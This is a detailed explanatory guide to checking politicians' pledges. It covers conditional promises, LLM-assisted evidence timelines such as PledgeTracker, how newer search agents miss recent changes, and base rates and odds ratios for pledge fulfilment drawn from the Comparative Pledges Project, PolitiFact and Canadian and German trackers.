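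A claim-checker that treated promises as statements in formal logic would wrongly record this one as kept, because "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. A politician could then build up a perfect record by attaching impossible conditions to extravagant offers. Recording the promise as broken would also be wrong, because Trump offered the money only in the event of a victory.

When a promise depends on a condition that isn't met, the sensible verdict is "condition not met", and the checker should leave the promise out of any percentage. If a politician kept seven promises, broke two and made one whose condition wasn't met, the rate is seven out of nine, or 78 percent. Counting the conditional promise as broken would lower the rate to 70 percent, and counting it as kept would raise it to 80 percent.

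This reasoning is weaker when the politician controls the condition. Trump could campaign for a Republican Congress, but he could not control whether voters elected one. By contrast, suppose a government promises to cut a tax once it has completed a spending review, and then never starts the review. Most voters would have taken the review as part of the promise, so the checker should report that the government failed to carry out the review.

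IBTimes UK also notes that two of Trump's earlier dividend plans came to nothing. Those failures would have been relevant to a forecast of whether he would pay if the Republicans won, but they have no bearing on the verdict now. Each earlier plan needs a separate verdict.

### What a checker can assert outright

A checker can state a claim without qualification if anyone who read the documents would have to accept it, whichever verdict scale they preferred. For example, it can state "Trump pardoned the January 6 defendants", "The 2025 tax law did not end taxes on Social Security" and "As of mid-October 2026, Parliament had not banned trail hunting". It can also say that PolitiFact rated a promise a compromise, because that is a fact about PolitiFact, but it should not present the rating as its own finding.

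When a pledge is unambiguous, we can call it "kept" without qualification. For example, Labour will have kept its pledge to ban trail hunting if the practice is illegal throughout England and Wales before the next election.

The checker needs to say "by this definition", or better, give the definition, whenever another reasonable definition would change the answer. This applies to nearly every use of "partly", to every percentage, and to promises in sweeping language. For example, Trump said "We will close the border", and the White House cites 98,708 apprehensions at the southwest border in the 2026 fiscal year, against more than 1.8 million a year under Biden. These figures support "kept" if closing the border means stopping the great majority of illegal crossings, but not if it means stopping all of them. The checker can state that apprehensions fell and then explain how the verdict depends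 on the meaning of "close".

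## Finding the evidence with a language model

An ordinary fact-check concerns something that has already happened, such as a minister's claim that unemployment fell last year. The evidence exists when the minister speaks, and the verdict rarely changes afterward unless someone made a mistake. Evidence about a pledge builds up over a whole term, in documents that may never mention the pledge. Later evidence can also reverse earlier evidence, as when a government leaves an international agreement and rejoins it before the next election.

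Governments also deliver large pledges in stages. A government that promised 100 new schools might open 30 in its first year and 20 in its second, and no single article would show whether it would reach 100. Earlier automated systems classified whether each article, taken alone, supported a promise. *PledgeTracker*, from the University of Cambridge, Queen Mary University of London and Full Fact, describes a system that builds a timeline instead. Each entry has an event, a date and a link to the source. If the system finds no progress, it returns an empty timeline.

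### From a pledge to a timeline

The user enters the pledge, who made it and when, and the period to search. For "We will ban trail hunting", the system first runs a Google search that combines the party's name, the pledge and its date, then searches for key phrases such as "trail hunting".

These first results are often sparse, so a small language model writes imaginary examples of documents that would count as evidence. The system finds the sentences in the downloaded pages that most resemble these examples, and the model writes a question about each one. One question was whether Labour planned a central mechanism for reporting animal welfare offenses. The system uses each question as a new search and repeats the process for two rounds.

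The extra searches matter because news about a pledge can appear in articles on other subjects. ShootingUK's October update on the trail hunting consultation, for example, appeared in an article about a review of traps for moles and crows. A single search for "trail hunting ban" could easily miss it.

Next, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reads each page and extracts events and their dates. If an article from 8 July 2024 describes something that happened "two days ago", the model should record 6 July. When a source gives only "Autumn 2023", the system files the event under 1 September 2023 so that it can sort the list. This works for sorting, but a checker that displayed the date would give readers a more precise date than the source did.

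Finally, GPT-4o labels each event as useful or not, guided by up to 50 examples that fact-checkers have labeled. An article that quotes critics calling trail hunting a "smokescreen" is on topic but reports no progress toward a ban, so the filter should drop it.

### How much the filter catches

The researchers first ran the system without its filter on 50 Labour pledges, covering July 2024 to March 2025. It extracted 1,559 events, and fact-checkers judged 26.6 percent of them, or about 415, useful. A useful event had to match its source, have the right date and be relevant to whether the pledge was fulfilled. The rest therefore include misreported and misdated events as well as irrelevant ones.

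Two Full Fact fact-checkers then used the complete system in their daily work from June to September 2025. They monitored 68 pledges, searching the previous seven days each time. They judged 513 events, including those the filter had rejected, and found 152 useful.

The filter's precision, the share of the events it kept that were useful, was 0.764. Its recall, the share of useful events that it kept, was 0.553. F1, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was 0.641. The filter kept about 110 events, of which 84 were useful, and discarded another 68 useful ones.

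GPT-4o's filtering, with an F1 of 0.641, was clearly better than no filtering. Keeping all 513 events would have given perfect recall and a precision of 0.296, for an F1 of 0.457. The margin was smaller in an earlier test on 361 events, where GPT-4o scored 0.633 and keeping everything would have scored about 0.54. Two smaller models scored 0.525 and 0.313 in that test, which is worse than not filtering.

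F1 also gives equal weight to precision and recall, but for this job missing a relevant event is worse than including an irrelevant one. A fact-checker can dismiss an irrelevant event in seconds but can't recover one that is never shown. In the earlier test, GPT-4o had a recall of 0.836 and a precision of 0.509, and a monitoring team might reasonably prefer that balance to the one in live use.

The recall figure has a more serious limitation, because it is measured against only the 152 useful events that the system had already extracted and leaves out anything its searches missed. The share of all relevant events that appeared in the final timelines could be well below 55 percent.

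A smaller test gives some idea of how well PledgeTracker's search works. For 13 monitoring requests, the researchers pooled the links from PledgeTracker, Google's top ten results, and GPT-4o with web search, and fact-checkers judged which ones were useful. PledgeTracker found 68 percent of the useful links, Google 15 percent and GPT-4o 2 percent. Only one of GPT-4o's 61 links fell within the requested dates.

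This comparison favors PledgeTracker, because the researchers chose requests for which it had already found at least one useful event. The two fact-checkers were also co-authors of the study. The pool leaves out any page that all three tools missed, so even 68 percent is probably too high. However, these limitations don't explain GPT-4o's problems with dates.

### "No progress found" is not "no progress made"

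Suppose a claim-checker monitors 100 pledges for a week. The government makes progress on 40 of them, with one reported event for each, and does nothing about the other 60. If the filter's recall is 55 percent, the checker shows progress on 22 pledges and misses it on 18. That leaves 78 empty timelines, of which 18, or 23 percent, are wrong.

That calculation ignores false alarms and assumes the search reached every event. If the search reached only 80 percent of them, the checker would show progress on about 18 pledges and miss it on 22, so 27 percent of the empty timelines would be wrong.

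The risk of missing every useful event falls when a pledge generates more news. If the filter had a 45 percent chance of missing each of three useful events independently, it would miss all three about 9 percent of the time. In practice the misses probably aren't independent, since a pledge that gets one obscure mention is likely to get several. An empty timeline is better evidence of inaction on income tax, which newspapers cover constantly, than on a minor regulation.

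A checker with an empty timeline should report that it found no progress in the sources it searched between two dates. To state that nothing happened, it needs a source that would have listed the event. For example, Parliament publishes a list of all bills. If no trail hunting bill is on it, the checker can state that the government has not introduced one, even if its news search was poor.

### What newer search agents still miss

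These tests used GPT-4o, which is several generations behind current models, and Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote the search questions and was small even in 2024. The 61 links are therefore a poor guide to what a chatbot would return today. Studies from 2026 test newer search agents (language models that can run their own web searches), but not on pledges.

*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on recent deaths and departures from office. One direct question was whether Anne Hidalgo, who left office in March 2026, was still mayor of Paris. The matching indirect request was for leaders of European capitals who could sign a pledge on behalf of their cities, and a model failed if it suggested Hidalgo.

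With high reasoning effort, nearly all the systems answered at least 96.5 percent of the direct questions about deaths correctly. When the request didn't mention the person, accuracy fell by a median of 27.5 points for deaths and 15 points for departures from office. More than half of the failures occurred because the model never searched to see whether the fact had changed.

"Will Labour ban trail hunting?" is an indirect request of this kind. Nothing in the question indicates that Britain changed prime minister in July 2026, and a model that fails to check might base its answer on what Keir Starmer's government intended. A developer can reduce this risk by including direct questions in every check: who is the prime minister now, has the responsible minister changed, has a court blocked the measure, and has anyone repealed it? Phukan and colleagues did not test this remedy, but their results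 suggest it would help.

Obscure recent facts are harder to find. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 difficult questions that depend on little-reported facts from the previous 90 days. Search agents scored 25 to 40 points lower on it than on an older benchmark, where they could answer many of the questions from memory. Human searchers needed about the same effort for both. In a separate experiment, four models used less than a third of the supporting evidence they had retrieved, so an agent can retrieve a relevant page without using it in its answer. This is a reason to extract events from each page separately, as PledgeTracker does, before asking a model for an overall judgment.

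Agents can also search the wrong period. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) found that legal search agents favored the period around their training cutoff. Training one agent on dated material made it put dates in its queries more often (502 times, against 97 to 227 for the other agents), and its answers fitted the relevant period better. In *TEMPO* (2026), which uses questions from online forums, the best of 12 retrieval systems covered 71.4 percent of the time periods that the questions required. A timeline that omits the period in which a government reversed course will mislead. Running a separate search for each quarter since the election is a simple precaution.

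A model can also get a date wrong by reporting a plan as an event. The trail hunting consultation was delayed from 2025 to 2026, so a model summarizing the original announcement could easily write "2025: government consults on ban". The article would be real and would mention 2025, so only someone who read its wording carefully would notice the mistake.

Summarizing can introduce other errors. Volunteers who checked machine-made news summaries for *NTS-CoT* (2026) found that the model sometimes added things that were not in the article when it summarized a single one, and sometimes left out important information or repeated itself when it combined reports about the same date. *TimelineReasoner* (2026) addresses omissions by having a reasoning model look for gaps in a draft timeline and search again to fill them. On news topics, this produced more accurate and complete timelines than earlier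 methods. This method seems well suited to pledges, because a consultation that closed months ago with no published response is a gap that should trigger another search.

### Laws that leave the work to a decree

Finding the right law may not be enough to show that a promise was kept, because the law can leave the promised action to a later decision by ministers. The Greek study *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* collects parliamentary speeches and the official text of the laws they concern, then uses Llama 3.3 to compare each promise with the law. The model labels a promise "fulfilled" if the law delivers it directly, "deferred" if delivery depends on a future ministerial decision or presidential decree, and "contradicted" if exceptions in the law negate it.

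The researchers tried this on nine promises about three laws, covering labor protection, public contracts and civil protection. The model labeled two promises fulfilled, five deferred and two contradicted. They conclude that Greek laws systematically defer commitments to later decrees, but nine hand-picked promises can't establish that. No legal expert has checked the labels.

The category itself is still useful. One article of the 2021 labor law left its conditions, procedure and all other details to a joint ministerial decision, due within six months. Ministers had not published that decision when the researchers did their analysis. A checker that read only the law would have missed that the article still lacked the rules needed to apply it.

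"Deferred" describes the text of a law at one moment, and a government may issue the decree the following week. A checker should therefore search for the decree rather than treat "deferred" as a final verdict. The Greek researchers plan to trace the links between laws and decrees across the official gazette but have not yet done so.

The same gap could arise in Britain, where an act can leave its starting date to regulations that a minister makes later. If Parliament passes a trail hunting ban in that form, the checker would have to look for the regulations as well as the act, and read the starting clause correctly. The Greek researchers warn that their model may mistake a delayed start for an exception that contradicts the main rule.

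### Publishing a timeline instead of a verdict

Full Fact uses language models to find evidence but not to decide what it means. Other organizations had warned Full Fact that pledge trackers tend to start well and then lapse because they take too much time, according to *Full Fact*, an account by JournalismAI, the program that helped fund the work. Full Fact's tracker, launched in November 2024, had covered 96 pledges by December 2026.

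Google's Gemini suggests questions that a general reader might have about a pledge. A separate system, which uses ChatGPT, searches repeatedly for updates and summarizes them in bullet points. Fact-checkers review everything before publication. Early on, the system treated a county council's hiring of 17 teachers as relevant to a national pledge on education. JournalismAI reports that the system's accuracy rose from 50 to 80 percent but doesn't define accuracy, so the figures can't be compared with PledgeTracker's scores.

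A case from PledgeTracker's live test shows why people should make the final judgment. Labour had promised to give Great British Energy, a new public company, £8.3 billion. In June 2025 the system found a government statement that Great British Energy and a second body, Great British Energy–Nuclear, would together invest more than £8.3 billion. An automated checker could easily have matched the two figures and marked the pledge as kept. Full Fact's staff noticed that the money would be split, updated their page and asked the government to explain.

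A timeline entry reporting that statement would have been correct whatever the government replied. The main advantage of a timeline is that each entry is a small claim a reader can check against its source, and new events don't make earlier entries false. A verdict also depends on the criterion, the deadline and the completeness of the search, and a reader who sees only the word "kept" will find it hard to detect an error in any of these.

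For trail hunting, a publishable timeline might look like this. The closing date comes from ShootingUK's *Trail hunting consultation closes 18 June* (2026).

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024, April 2025 | Government repeats that it intends to ban trail hunting | Full Fact |
| 26 March 2026 | Consultation on the ban opens | Full Fact |
| 18 June 2026 | Consultation closes | ShootingUK |
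| September 2026 | Government postpones its summary of the responses | Government consultation page |
| By 16 October 2026 | Analysis of the responses is still under way | ShootingUK |

Timelines can also mislead, because five entries in a row can look like steady progress even when the first only repeats the promise and the last two report delay. Links to sources don't guarantee accuracy either. Full Fact's staff found that some of PledgeTracker's event descriptions did not match the linked documents, and many readers will never open them.

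Before publication, a person should open every source and confirm that it supports the entry, that the date is when the event happened and not just when the article was published, and that the event concerns this pledge and not a local or similar one. The entry should link to an official document where one exists. Defra's consultation document, for example, is better evidence of what the government proposed than a news story about it. The person should also search for later reversals, which may be missing even if the list is otherwise accurate.

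Adding a verdict to the evidence takes a further decision. At Full Fact, a fact-checker discusses the evidence with at least two senior colleagues before giving a pledge a status. If the government changes a pledge, Full Fact rates the original "not kept" and may track the new version separately. A model that only matched the latest announcement to the latest wording could miss the change and report the pledge as kept.

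Even a carefully maintained human tracker can be out of date. In early December 2026, Full Fact's entry on trail hunting was still dated 27 May, before the consultation closed and the prime minister changed. Full Fact says it may have checked a pledge after the date shown and found nothing significant to add. A claim-checker can't tell whether that happened, so it should cite the "in progress" rating with its date and search for evidence from the months since.

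## How often governing parties keep their pledges

A timeline can show how far the trail hunting ban has progressed, but not how likely the government is to fulfill the pledge. A claim-checker needs a base rate to estimate that likelihood, and the Comparative Pledges Project has the largest collection of comparable rates.

The Project's totals differ slightly from version to version. In the open preprint by Thomson and colleagues, parties that went on to govern made 8,547 of the 18,743 pledges and at least partly fulfilled 5,044 of them, or 59 percent. Their 2017 article covers over 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns, three more campaigns than the preprint. In a later analysis of the enlarged dataset, the rate for governing parties is 61 percent. That analysis includes 7,770 of their pledges, fewer than the preprint despite the extra campaigns. Because the two percentages cover different sets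 of pledges, the difference is not evidence that parties have become more reliable.

### Rates by country and type of government

| Pledges | At least partly fulfilled | Version |
|---|---|---|
| All governing parties, 12 countries | 59% (5,044 of 8,547) | Preprint |
| All governing parties, 12 countries | 61% | Enlarged dataset |
| UK, five single-party majority governments, 1974–1997 | 86% (494 of 575) | Preprint |
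| Sweden, three single-party minority governments, 1994–2006 | 87% (112 of 129) | Preprint |
| Sweden, one majority coalition, 2006–2010 | 68% (92 of 135) | Preprint |
| Canada, one single-party minority government, 2004–2006 | 72% | Preprint |
| Netherlands, coalitions | 57% | Enlarged dataset |
| Governing parties' status quo pledges | 89% (671 of 755) | Preprint |
| Governing parties' pledges to change something | 56% (4,373 of 7,792) | Calculated from the preprint |
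| Germany, opposition parties | 45% | Preprint |

Every figure in the table is for pledges that were at least partly fulfilled. The data for Italy and Spain include only two verdicts, "not fulfilled" and "at least partly fulfilled", so it's impossible to calculate a rate for fully kept pledges across all twelve countries.

The 59 percent is also calculated across all pledges rather than averaged across countries, so countries with longer programs, or more programs in the data, weigh more. British parties made only 575 of the 8,547 pledges, but excluding them lowers the rate to 57 percent.

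Pledges to keep the status quo also raise the overall rate a little. Without the 755 status quo pledges, governing parties at least partly fulfilled 56 percent of their pledges. The trail hunting pledge is not a status quo pledge, because it would change the law. Excluding status quo pledges would probably make little difference in Britain, because British parties' overall rate is already close to the 89 percent for status quo pledges.

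Thomson and colleagues found the highest rates of pledge fulfillment in the UK, Sweden, Portugal, Spain and Canada, where nearly all the governing parties they studied governed alone. Rates were lower in Germany and the Netherlands, and lowest in Ireland, Bulgaria, Austria and Italy. American presidents' parties did better than parties in most of the coalition systems, but worse than parties in parliamentary countries where one party normally governs.

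A national fulfillment rate can hide large differences between policy areas. Praprotnik, one of the Project's researchers, sorted Austrian election promises from six legislative terms between 1990 and 2013 into ten policy areas. The share at least partly fulfilled ranged from 32 to 73 percent. Applying a single Austrian rate to every promise could therefore misstate the rate for some policy areas by 20 points or more in either direction.

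### What the British figure covers

The British rate of 86 percent is the obvious starting point for the trail hunting pledge, because Labour also governs alone with a majority. But the figure is old, since it covers one Labour and four Conservative governments, the last of which left office in 1997.

The age of the 86 percent figure is not by itself a reason to discard it, since the enlarged dataset shows no clear trend over time in how many pledges parties keep. The change of prime minister in 2026 is not a reason either, because the figure already includes pledges that one prime minister made and another inherited. Two of the five governments changed leaders partway through, from Harold Wilson to James Callaghan in 1976 and from Margaret Thatcher to John Major in 1990, and the researchers counted each as one government.

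The small number of governments is a bigger problem. A recession or an early election can stop a government from keeping dozens of pledges at once, so the 575 pledges aren't independent of each other. The margin of error is therefore wider than the roughly three percentage points either way that it would be if they were. The sample is in effect five British governments, and a sixth could do much better or worse.

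### Three Canadian governments under one leader

It is easier to judge how much worse the record is in Canada, where the Polimeter tracked the Liberals through three governments under Justin Trudeau. The party, the leader and the tracker stayed the same, so none of them can explain the differences between the three governments.

| Government | Promises | Fully fulfilled | At least partly fulfilled |
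|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019, majority | 353 | 67% | 93% |
| 2019–2021, minority | 343 | – | 52% |
| 2021–2025, minority | 354 | 44% | 76% |
| Average of federal governments since 1993 | – | 56% | 70% |

(The article in Policy Options puts the first government's total at 92.2 percent, but its own counts, 236 promises fully and 92 partly fulfilled out of 353, come to 92.9.)

The fulfillment rate fell by 41 percentage points from Trudeau's first government to his second, so the 2015–2019 record was a poor predictor of the next term, even with the same leader and party. The pooled rate for all three governments, about 74 percent, is a better starting point for predicting a fourth government's rate, but it gives little indication of how much that rate might differ.

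The last government was above the Canadian average for promises at least partly kept but below it for promises fully kept, so a Liberal and a Conservative could each accurately quote one of these comparisons and reach opposite conclusions. A checker also cannot convert one rate into the other, because the share of at least partly kept promises that were fully kept varies between governments. It was 72 percent in Trudeau's first government and 58 percent in the last one.

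The Polimeter draws on more than party platforms, so these rates are best compared across Canadian governments, not with the Project's figures.

### Final totals for three American presidencies

PolitiFact has final ratings for Barack Obama's two terms, Donald Trump's first and Joe Biden's only one.

| President | Kept | Compromise | Broken | Kept or compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2009–2017 | 255 | 146 | 125 | 76% |
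| Trump, 2017–2021 | 24 | 23 | 55 | 46% |
| Biden, 2021–2025 | 33 | 32 | 34 | 66% |

The Biden totals come from *Did Joe Biden keep these 99 promises?* (Jacobson and Putterman, 2025), and the Trump totals come from PolitiFact's *Trump-O-Meter*. The *Obameter* scorecard adds up to 526 promises, although PolitiFact tracked 533. Its published figures of 48 percent kept, 28 percent compromise and 24 percent broken fit the total of 526.

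The presidents are hard to rank by the last column. Jacobson and Putterman warn against comparing Obama with the other two, since he had eight years to deliver and the journalists tracked about five times as many of his promises. Many of his promises were very detailed, and a president may find it easier to make a small administrative change than to replace the health insurance system. Trump and Biden make a fairer comparison, with one term and about a hundred promises each, but a different selection of promises might have narrowed or widened the 20-point gap between them.

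The verdicts don't match the Project's either. In PolitiFact's *The Obameter*, "Promise Kept" includes promises that the president "largely fulfilled", and "Compromise" requires a significant achievement, even if it falls well short of the pledge. If a party promises to cut a tax from 25 percent to 20, the Project would rate both a cut that nearly reaches 20 and a token cut as partly fulfilled, while journalists could reasonably call the promise kept in the first case and broken in the second. So "Promise Kept" probably covers more pledges than "fully fulfilled", while "Promise Kept" and "Compromise" together probably cover fewer than "at least partly fulfilled".

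PolitiFact's totals can change even after a president leaves office. When Trump left in January 2021, it counted 25 promises kept and 54 broken. The scorecard now lists 24 kept and 55 broken, so the journalists have revised at least one verdict since then. Changing one verdict out of 102 hardly affects the rate, but a claim-checker that quotes the total should give the date of the count.

### Recent counts from Germany and elsewhere in Europe

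Recent German counts mostly use the coalition agreement, which the governing parties negotiate after the election, rather than their campaign programs. The partners can drop pledges they disagree on during those negotiations. A fulfillment rate based on the agreement is useful for judging the government, but a voter who wants to know what became of one party's program needs a different count.

In *Mehr Koalition wagen*, Vehrkamp and Matthieß (2023) counted 453 promises in the 2021 coalition agreement between the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Free Democrats. After 20 months the coalition had carried out 38 percent and started on another 26 percent. The 38 percent includes promises carried out only in part, according to TIDuP's *Jahresrückblick 2023*, a yearbook from a political research institute in Trier.

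The previous government, a coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, had reached 53 percent at the same stage. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2021), a German foundation, reports that this earlier government had fully carried out 48 percent of its promises by then. But the 2021 coalition had made many more promises, and Das Progressive Zentrum (2023), a Berlin think tank, points out that it was slightly ahead in absolute terms, with 174 promises carried out against 154. A government that promises more can therefore deliver more and still have a lower percentage. Readers need the percentage to judge how far to trust a given promise and the count to judge how much the government got done.

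The share of pledges kept by the middle of a term is a poor base rate for the whole term. Bitkom's *Monitor Digitalpolitik* (2025) tracked the same coalition's 334 digital policy projects. The government had completed 38 of them (11 percent) by July 2023 and 126 (38 percent) by February 2025, after the coalition had collapsed. The 38 percent matches the halfway figure for the whole coalition agreement only by coincidence, because it covers one policy area and excludes another 173 projects that were under way. Bitkom, an association of digital companies with an interest in seeing the projects finished, estimated that the coalition would have completed barely half of them even if it had survived.

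Portugal, by contrast, has a long series based on party programs. *Compliance with electoral programmes in Portugal* covers 6,367 promises over seven legislatures from 1995 to 2019 and finds consistently high fulfillment. Short-term promises were more common than long-term ones, but governments fulfilled both at the same rate. These findings make it somewhat less likely that Portugal's high rate in the Project's data, which come from only two governments, was due to chance.

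Ireland has had a greater variety of governments. *Governing together in good and bad times* (Thomson and Costello, 2015) covers eleven between 1977 and 2011, including single-party governments and coalitions, with and without majorities. A more recent study, *The Record of the Outgoing Government*, follows the 2020 manifestos of three coalition parties. The number of pledges each party delivered was roughly in proportion to its size, contrary to a popular belief that the Greens had outsized influence. The parties' fulfillment rates could still differ. For example, a small party that delivered 30 of 50 pledges (60%) would have a higher rate than a large one that delivered 120 of 300 (40%).

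The same distinction matters for an Austrian headline from August 2026. Heute's *Enthüllt* (2026) reported a University of Graz analysis in which the Social Democrats had fulfilled the fewest election promises of the governing parties, well behind the People's Party and the liberal Neos. Before repeating this, a checker should find out whether "fewest" refers to a number or a share. It should also say that the result was provisional because the coalition was still in office.

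### Where the numbers run out

None of the Project's twelve countries is in Asia, Africa or Latin America, and France is not among them either. Thomson and colleagues call for research on non-Western democracies. If a user asks about a pledge in France, India, South Korea or Brazil, the checker should look for a national count instead of using the 59 percent. Even among the twelve countries, the rates in the table range from 57 to 87 percent, and we have no particular reason to expect an Indian or Brazilian government to fall in the middle.

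A national count may still be unsuitable as a base rate if, for example, it covers only selected promises or an unfinished term. If the checker finds no suitable count, it can report that it has no base rate for the country and rely on evidence about the particular pledge.

The evidence also has gaps within the twelve countries. The preprint covers no British government after 1997. Full Fact's tracker covers the current government, but it has assessed only about a third of the manifesto's measurable commitments, and many of those still have no final verdict. For Germany's 2021 coalition, Bitkom's end-of-term figures cover only digital policy.

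The researchers also left out governments that lasted less than a year, most of them Bulgarian. This was reasonable, since a three-month caretaker government is poor evidence of how parties normally treat their programs. But the published rates therefore apply only to governments that lasted at least a year. In a country where governments often fall sooner, a forecast made on election day should be lower than those rates.

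### The calculation before an election

Before an election, nobody knows for certain which parties will govern. A checker that applied the 86 percent to every British manifesto would be assuming that all the parties were going to win. It needs to combine two rates, weighted by the party's chance of taking office:

P(fulfilled) = P(office) × rate for governing parties + P(opposition) × rate for opposition parties

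Suppose that shortly before the 2024 election a checker gave Labour a 95 percent chance of governing alone. Thomson and colleagues found that British opposition parties see fewer of their pledges fulfilled than opposition parties elsewhere, so we can assume a rate of 20 percent. The chance that an average Labour pledge would be at least partly fulfilled was then 0.95 × 86 + 0.05 × 20, or about 83 percent. With the German opposition rate of 45 percent, it would be 84 percent. When a party is the clear favorite, the assumed opposition rate has very little effect on the estimate.

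The choice of opposition rate matters far more for an underdog. If a party has a 30 percent chance of office, the same calculation gives 40 percent with the lower opposition rate and 57 percent with the higher one. The opposition rates are also the less certain part of the calculation. The data for Austria and Italy include no opposition pledges, and the figure for opposition parties facing minority coalitions rests on one Irish party in 1997. *Understanding the pledge fulfilment of opposition parties using evidence from Portugal* (2019) notes that most earlier work concentrated on governments and disregarded other parliamentary parties. For an underdog, the checker should give the range rather than a single number.

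Where coalitions are common, the chance of holding office can be split into the chance of governing alone and the chance of joining a coalition. A hypothetical Swedish party might have a 40 percent chance of governing alone, a 30 percent chance of joining a majority coalition and a 30 percent chance of opposition. Using the two Swedish rates and, for lack of a better figure, the German opposition rate, the estimate is 0.4 × 87 + 0.3 × 68 + 0.3 × 45, or about 69 percent.

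The checker also has to work out what the user is asking. For the British underdog with a 30 percent chance of office, the answer to "Will they do it if they win?" is the governing rate alone, 86 percent. The answer to "Will they win and do it?" is the first half of the formula, 0.3 × 86, or about 26 percent. "Will it happen?" requires the whole formula, because another party might do the same thing. A user who asked the second question but got the answer to the first would be far too optimistic.

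An average opposition rate can also be wrong for a particular pledge. If Labour had lost in 2024 to a party that wanted to keep trail hunting legal, the chance of a ban would have been close to zero. Using that chance instead of the average lowers the pre-election estimate from 83 percent to about 82. Once Labour had won, the opposition rate no longer mattered, and the starting estimate rose to 86 percent.

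## What raises or lowers the chance that a pledge is kept

The 86 percent for British governing parties is an average over pledges made in different circumstances. To adjust it for a particular pledge, a claim-checker needs to know which circumstances matter and by how much. Thomson and colleagues estimated these effects with a statistical model of 7,059 pledges from 76 programs of parties that went on to govern. They left out status quo pledges and counted a pledge only once when several coalition partners shared it.

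### Odds ratios and percentages

The model is a logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes with two possible values. Here the outcome is whether the party at least partly fulfilled the pledge. The method uses odds instead of probabilities. If the probability of fulfillment is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 80 percent means odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Parties keep four such pledges for every one they break. The equation is:

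ln(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a condition, such as whether the party governed in a coalition (1 for yes, 0 for no) or how many years the government lasted. The researchers use software to find the values of b that best fit what happened to the pledges. Because the equation adds logarithms, each condition multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, e^b, called its odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means the condition makes no difference, and a ratio below 1 means it goes with fewer kept pledges.

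The odds that a pledge is kept are 0.34 times as high for a party in a majority coalition as for a party that governs alone with a majority. If a pledge has an 80 percent chance of being kept under a single-party majority, its odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. Under a majority coalition, the odds would be 4 × 0.34 = 1.36, which is a probability of 1.36/(1 + 1.36), or about 58 percent.

The ratio of 0.34 applies to the odds, not the probability, so its effect in percentage points depends on the starting probability. It lowers a 95 percent chance to 87 percent and a 50 percent chance to 25 percent. Misreading it as a 66 percent cut in the probability would wrongly take an 80 percent chance down to 27 percent.

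In their preprint, Thomson and colleagues write that the odds for majority coalitions are 76 percent lower, but the correct figure is 66 percent. The coefficient in their results is −1.09, which gives an odds ratio of e^−1.09, or about 0.34.

| Condition | Compared with | Odds ratio | An 80% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority coalition | Single-party majority | 0.34 | 58% |
| Minority coalition | Single-party majority | 0.28 | 53% |
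| Party holds the chief executive's post | Party without it | 1.85 | 88% |
| Another coalition partner made a similar pledge | No partner did | 1.95 | 89% |
| Partners wrote a joint program before the election | Separate programs | 2.92 | 92% |
| Government lasts a year longer | – | 1.44 | 85% |
| Economic growth is one point higher | – | 1.12 | 82% |
| Party was in opposition but had governed before | Party was already in office | 0.75 | 75% |
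| Party had never governed | Party was already in office | 0.54 | 68% |
| Presidential system (only the United States) | Parliamentary system | 0.36 | 59% |

All of these ratios except the 0.75 for experienced opposition parties are statistically significant at the 5 percent level, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up less than 5 percent of the time if the condition had no effect.

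### What coalitions change

A party that governs alone can turn its program into law without bargaining with coalition partners. In a coalition, the prime minister's party has an advantage because it usually leads the coalition talks and can make a vote in parliament a test of confidence in the government. When two partners have promised the same thing, they have less to bargain over.

The ratios in the table come from three versions of the model, so a checker can't multiply ratios from different versions. The 0.34 is an average for all parties in majority coalitions, including those that held the prime minister's post. In the version that accounts for who held the post, the ratio is 0.41 for the prime minister's party and 0.41/1.85, or 0.22, for a junior partner. A pledge with an 80 percent chance of being kept under a single-party majority would have a 62 percent chance if the prime minister's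 party made it and 47 percent if a junior partner did. Multiplying 0.34 by 1.85 would give the prime minister's party 72 percent, nearly ten points too high.

It's less clear that sharing power causes the difference. Countries with coalitions may differ from other countries in many ways, so Thomson and colleagues also ran the model with country fixed effects, which compare governments only with others in the same country. The gap between coalitions and single-party governments remained in a simple version of this test. When they added the chief executive's post and other controls, the coalition effects were still negative but no longer statistically significant.

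Comparing single-party and coalition governments is a demanding test for these data, because only Bulgaria, Ireland and Sweden had both. The two Swedish rates in the previous section, 87 percent for parties governing alone and 68 percent in a coalition, give an odds ratio of about 0.32, close to the full model's 0.34, but they include only one coalition. The researchers also suggest that the chief executive's post may explain the gap, since a party that governs alone always holds it.

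This matters little to a forecast for a country that always has coalitions, because the national base rate already includes their effect. It would matter if Britain elected another coalition. Applying 0.34 to the British 86 percent gives 68 percent, which would be too low if the gap reflects lasting differences between countries.

Thomson and colleagues found that single-party governments without a majority were no worse at keeping pledges than those with one. According to Policy Options, minority governments in Canada deliver fewer of their promises than majority governments, but they also tend to fall sooner. A checker that has already lowered its estimate that a pledge will be kept because a government may fall early should not lower it again because the government lacks a majority.

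### Factors with no clear effect

Thomson and colleagues found no clear evidence that parties keep more of their pledges in policy areas where they hold the ministry (odds ratio 1.15, p = 0.42), although some political scientists expect this. This may be because ministers are bound by compromises made by the whole coalition. So a checker should not rate a Green party's environmental pledges as more likely to be kept just because the party holds the environment ministry.

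The ideological distance between coalition partners had no clear effect either, with a ratio of 1.20 (p = 0.36). This may be because parties far apart on the political spectrum often care about different issues, so each can concede the issues that matter more to the other. Federalism, a second chamber of parliament and membership of the European Union also made no significant difference.

These results don't prove the effects are zero. The 95 percent confidence interval for holding the ministry, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 0.8 to 1.6, so a moderate advantage is still possible. The checker should leave such factors out of its calculation but should not tell users they are irrelevant.

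### Adjusting the rate for trail hunting

Most of the factors in the table don't change the estimate for Labour's pledge. The British base rate already describes single-party majority governments that lasted about four or five years, so the checker shouldn't adjust for the type of government, the prime minister's post or a full term. It shouldn't adjust for growth either, because when Thomson and colleagues looked at single-party governments separately, the ratio for growth was 0.96 and not significant.

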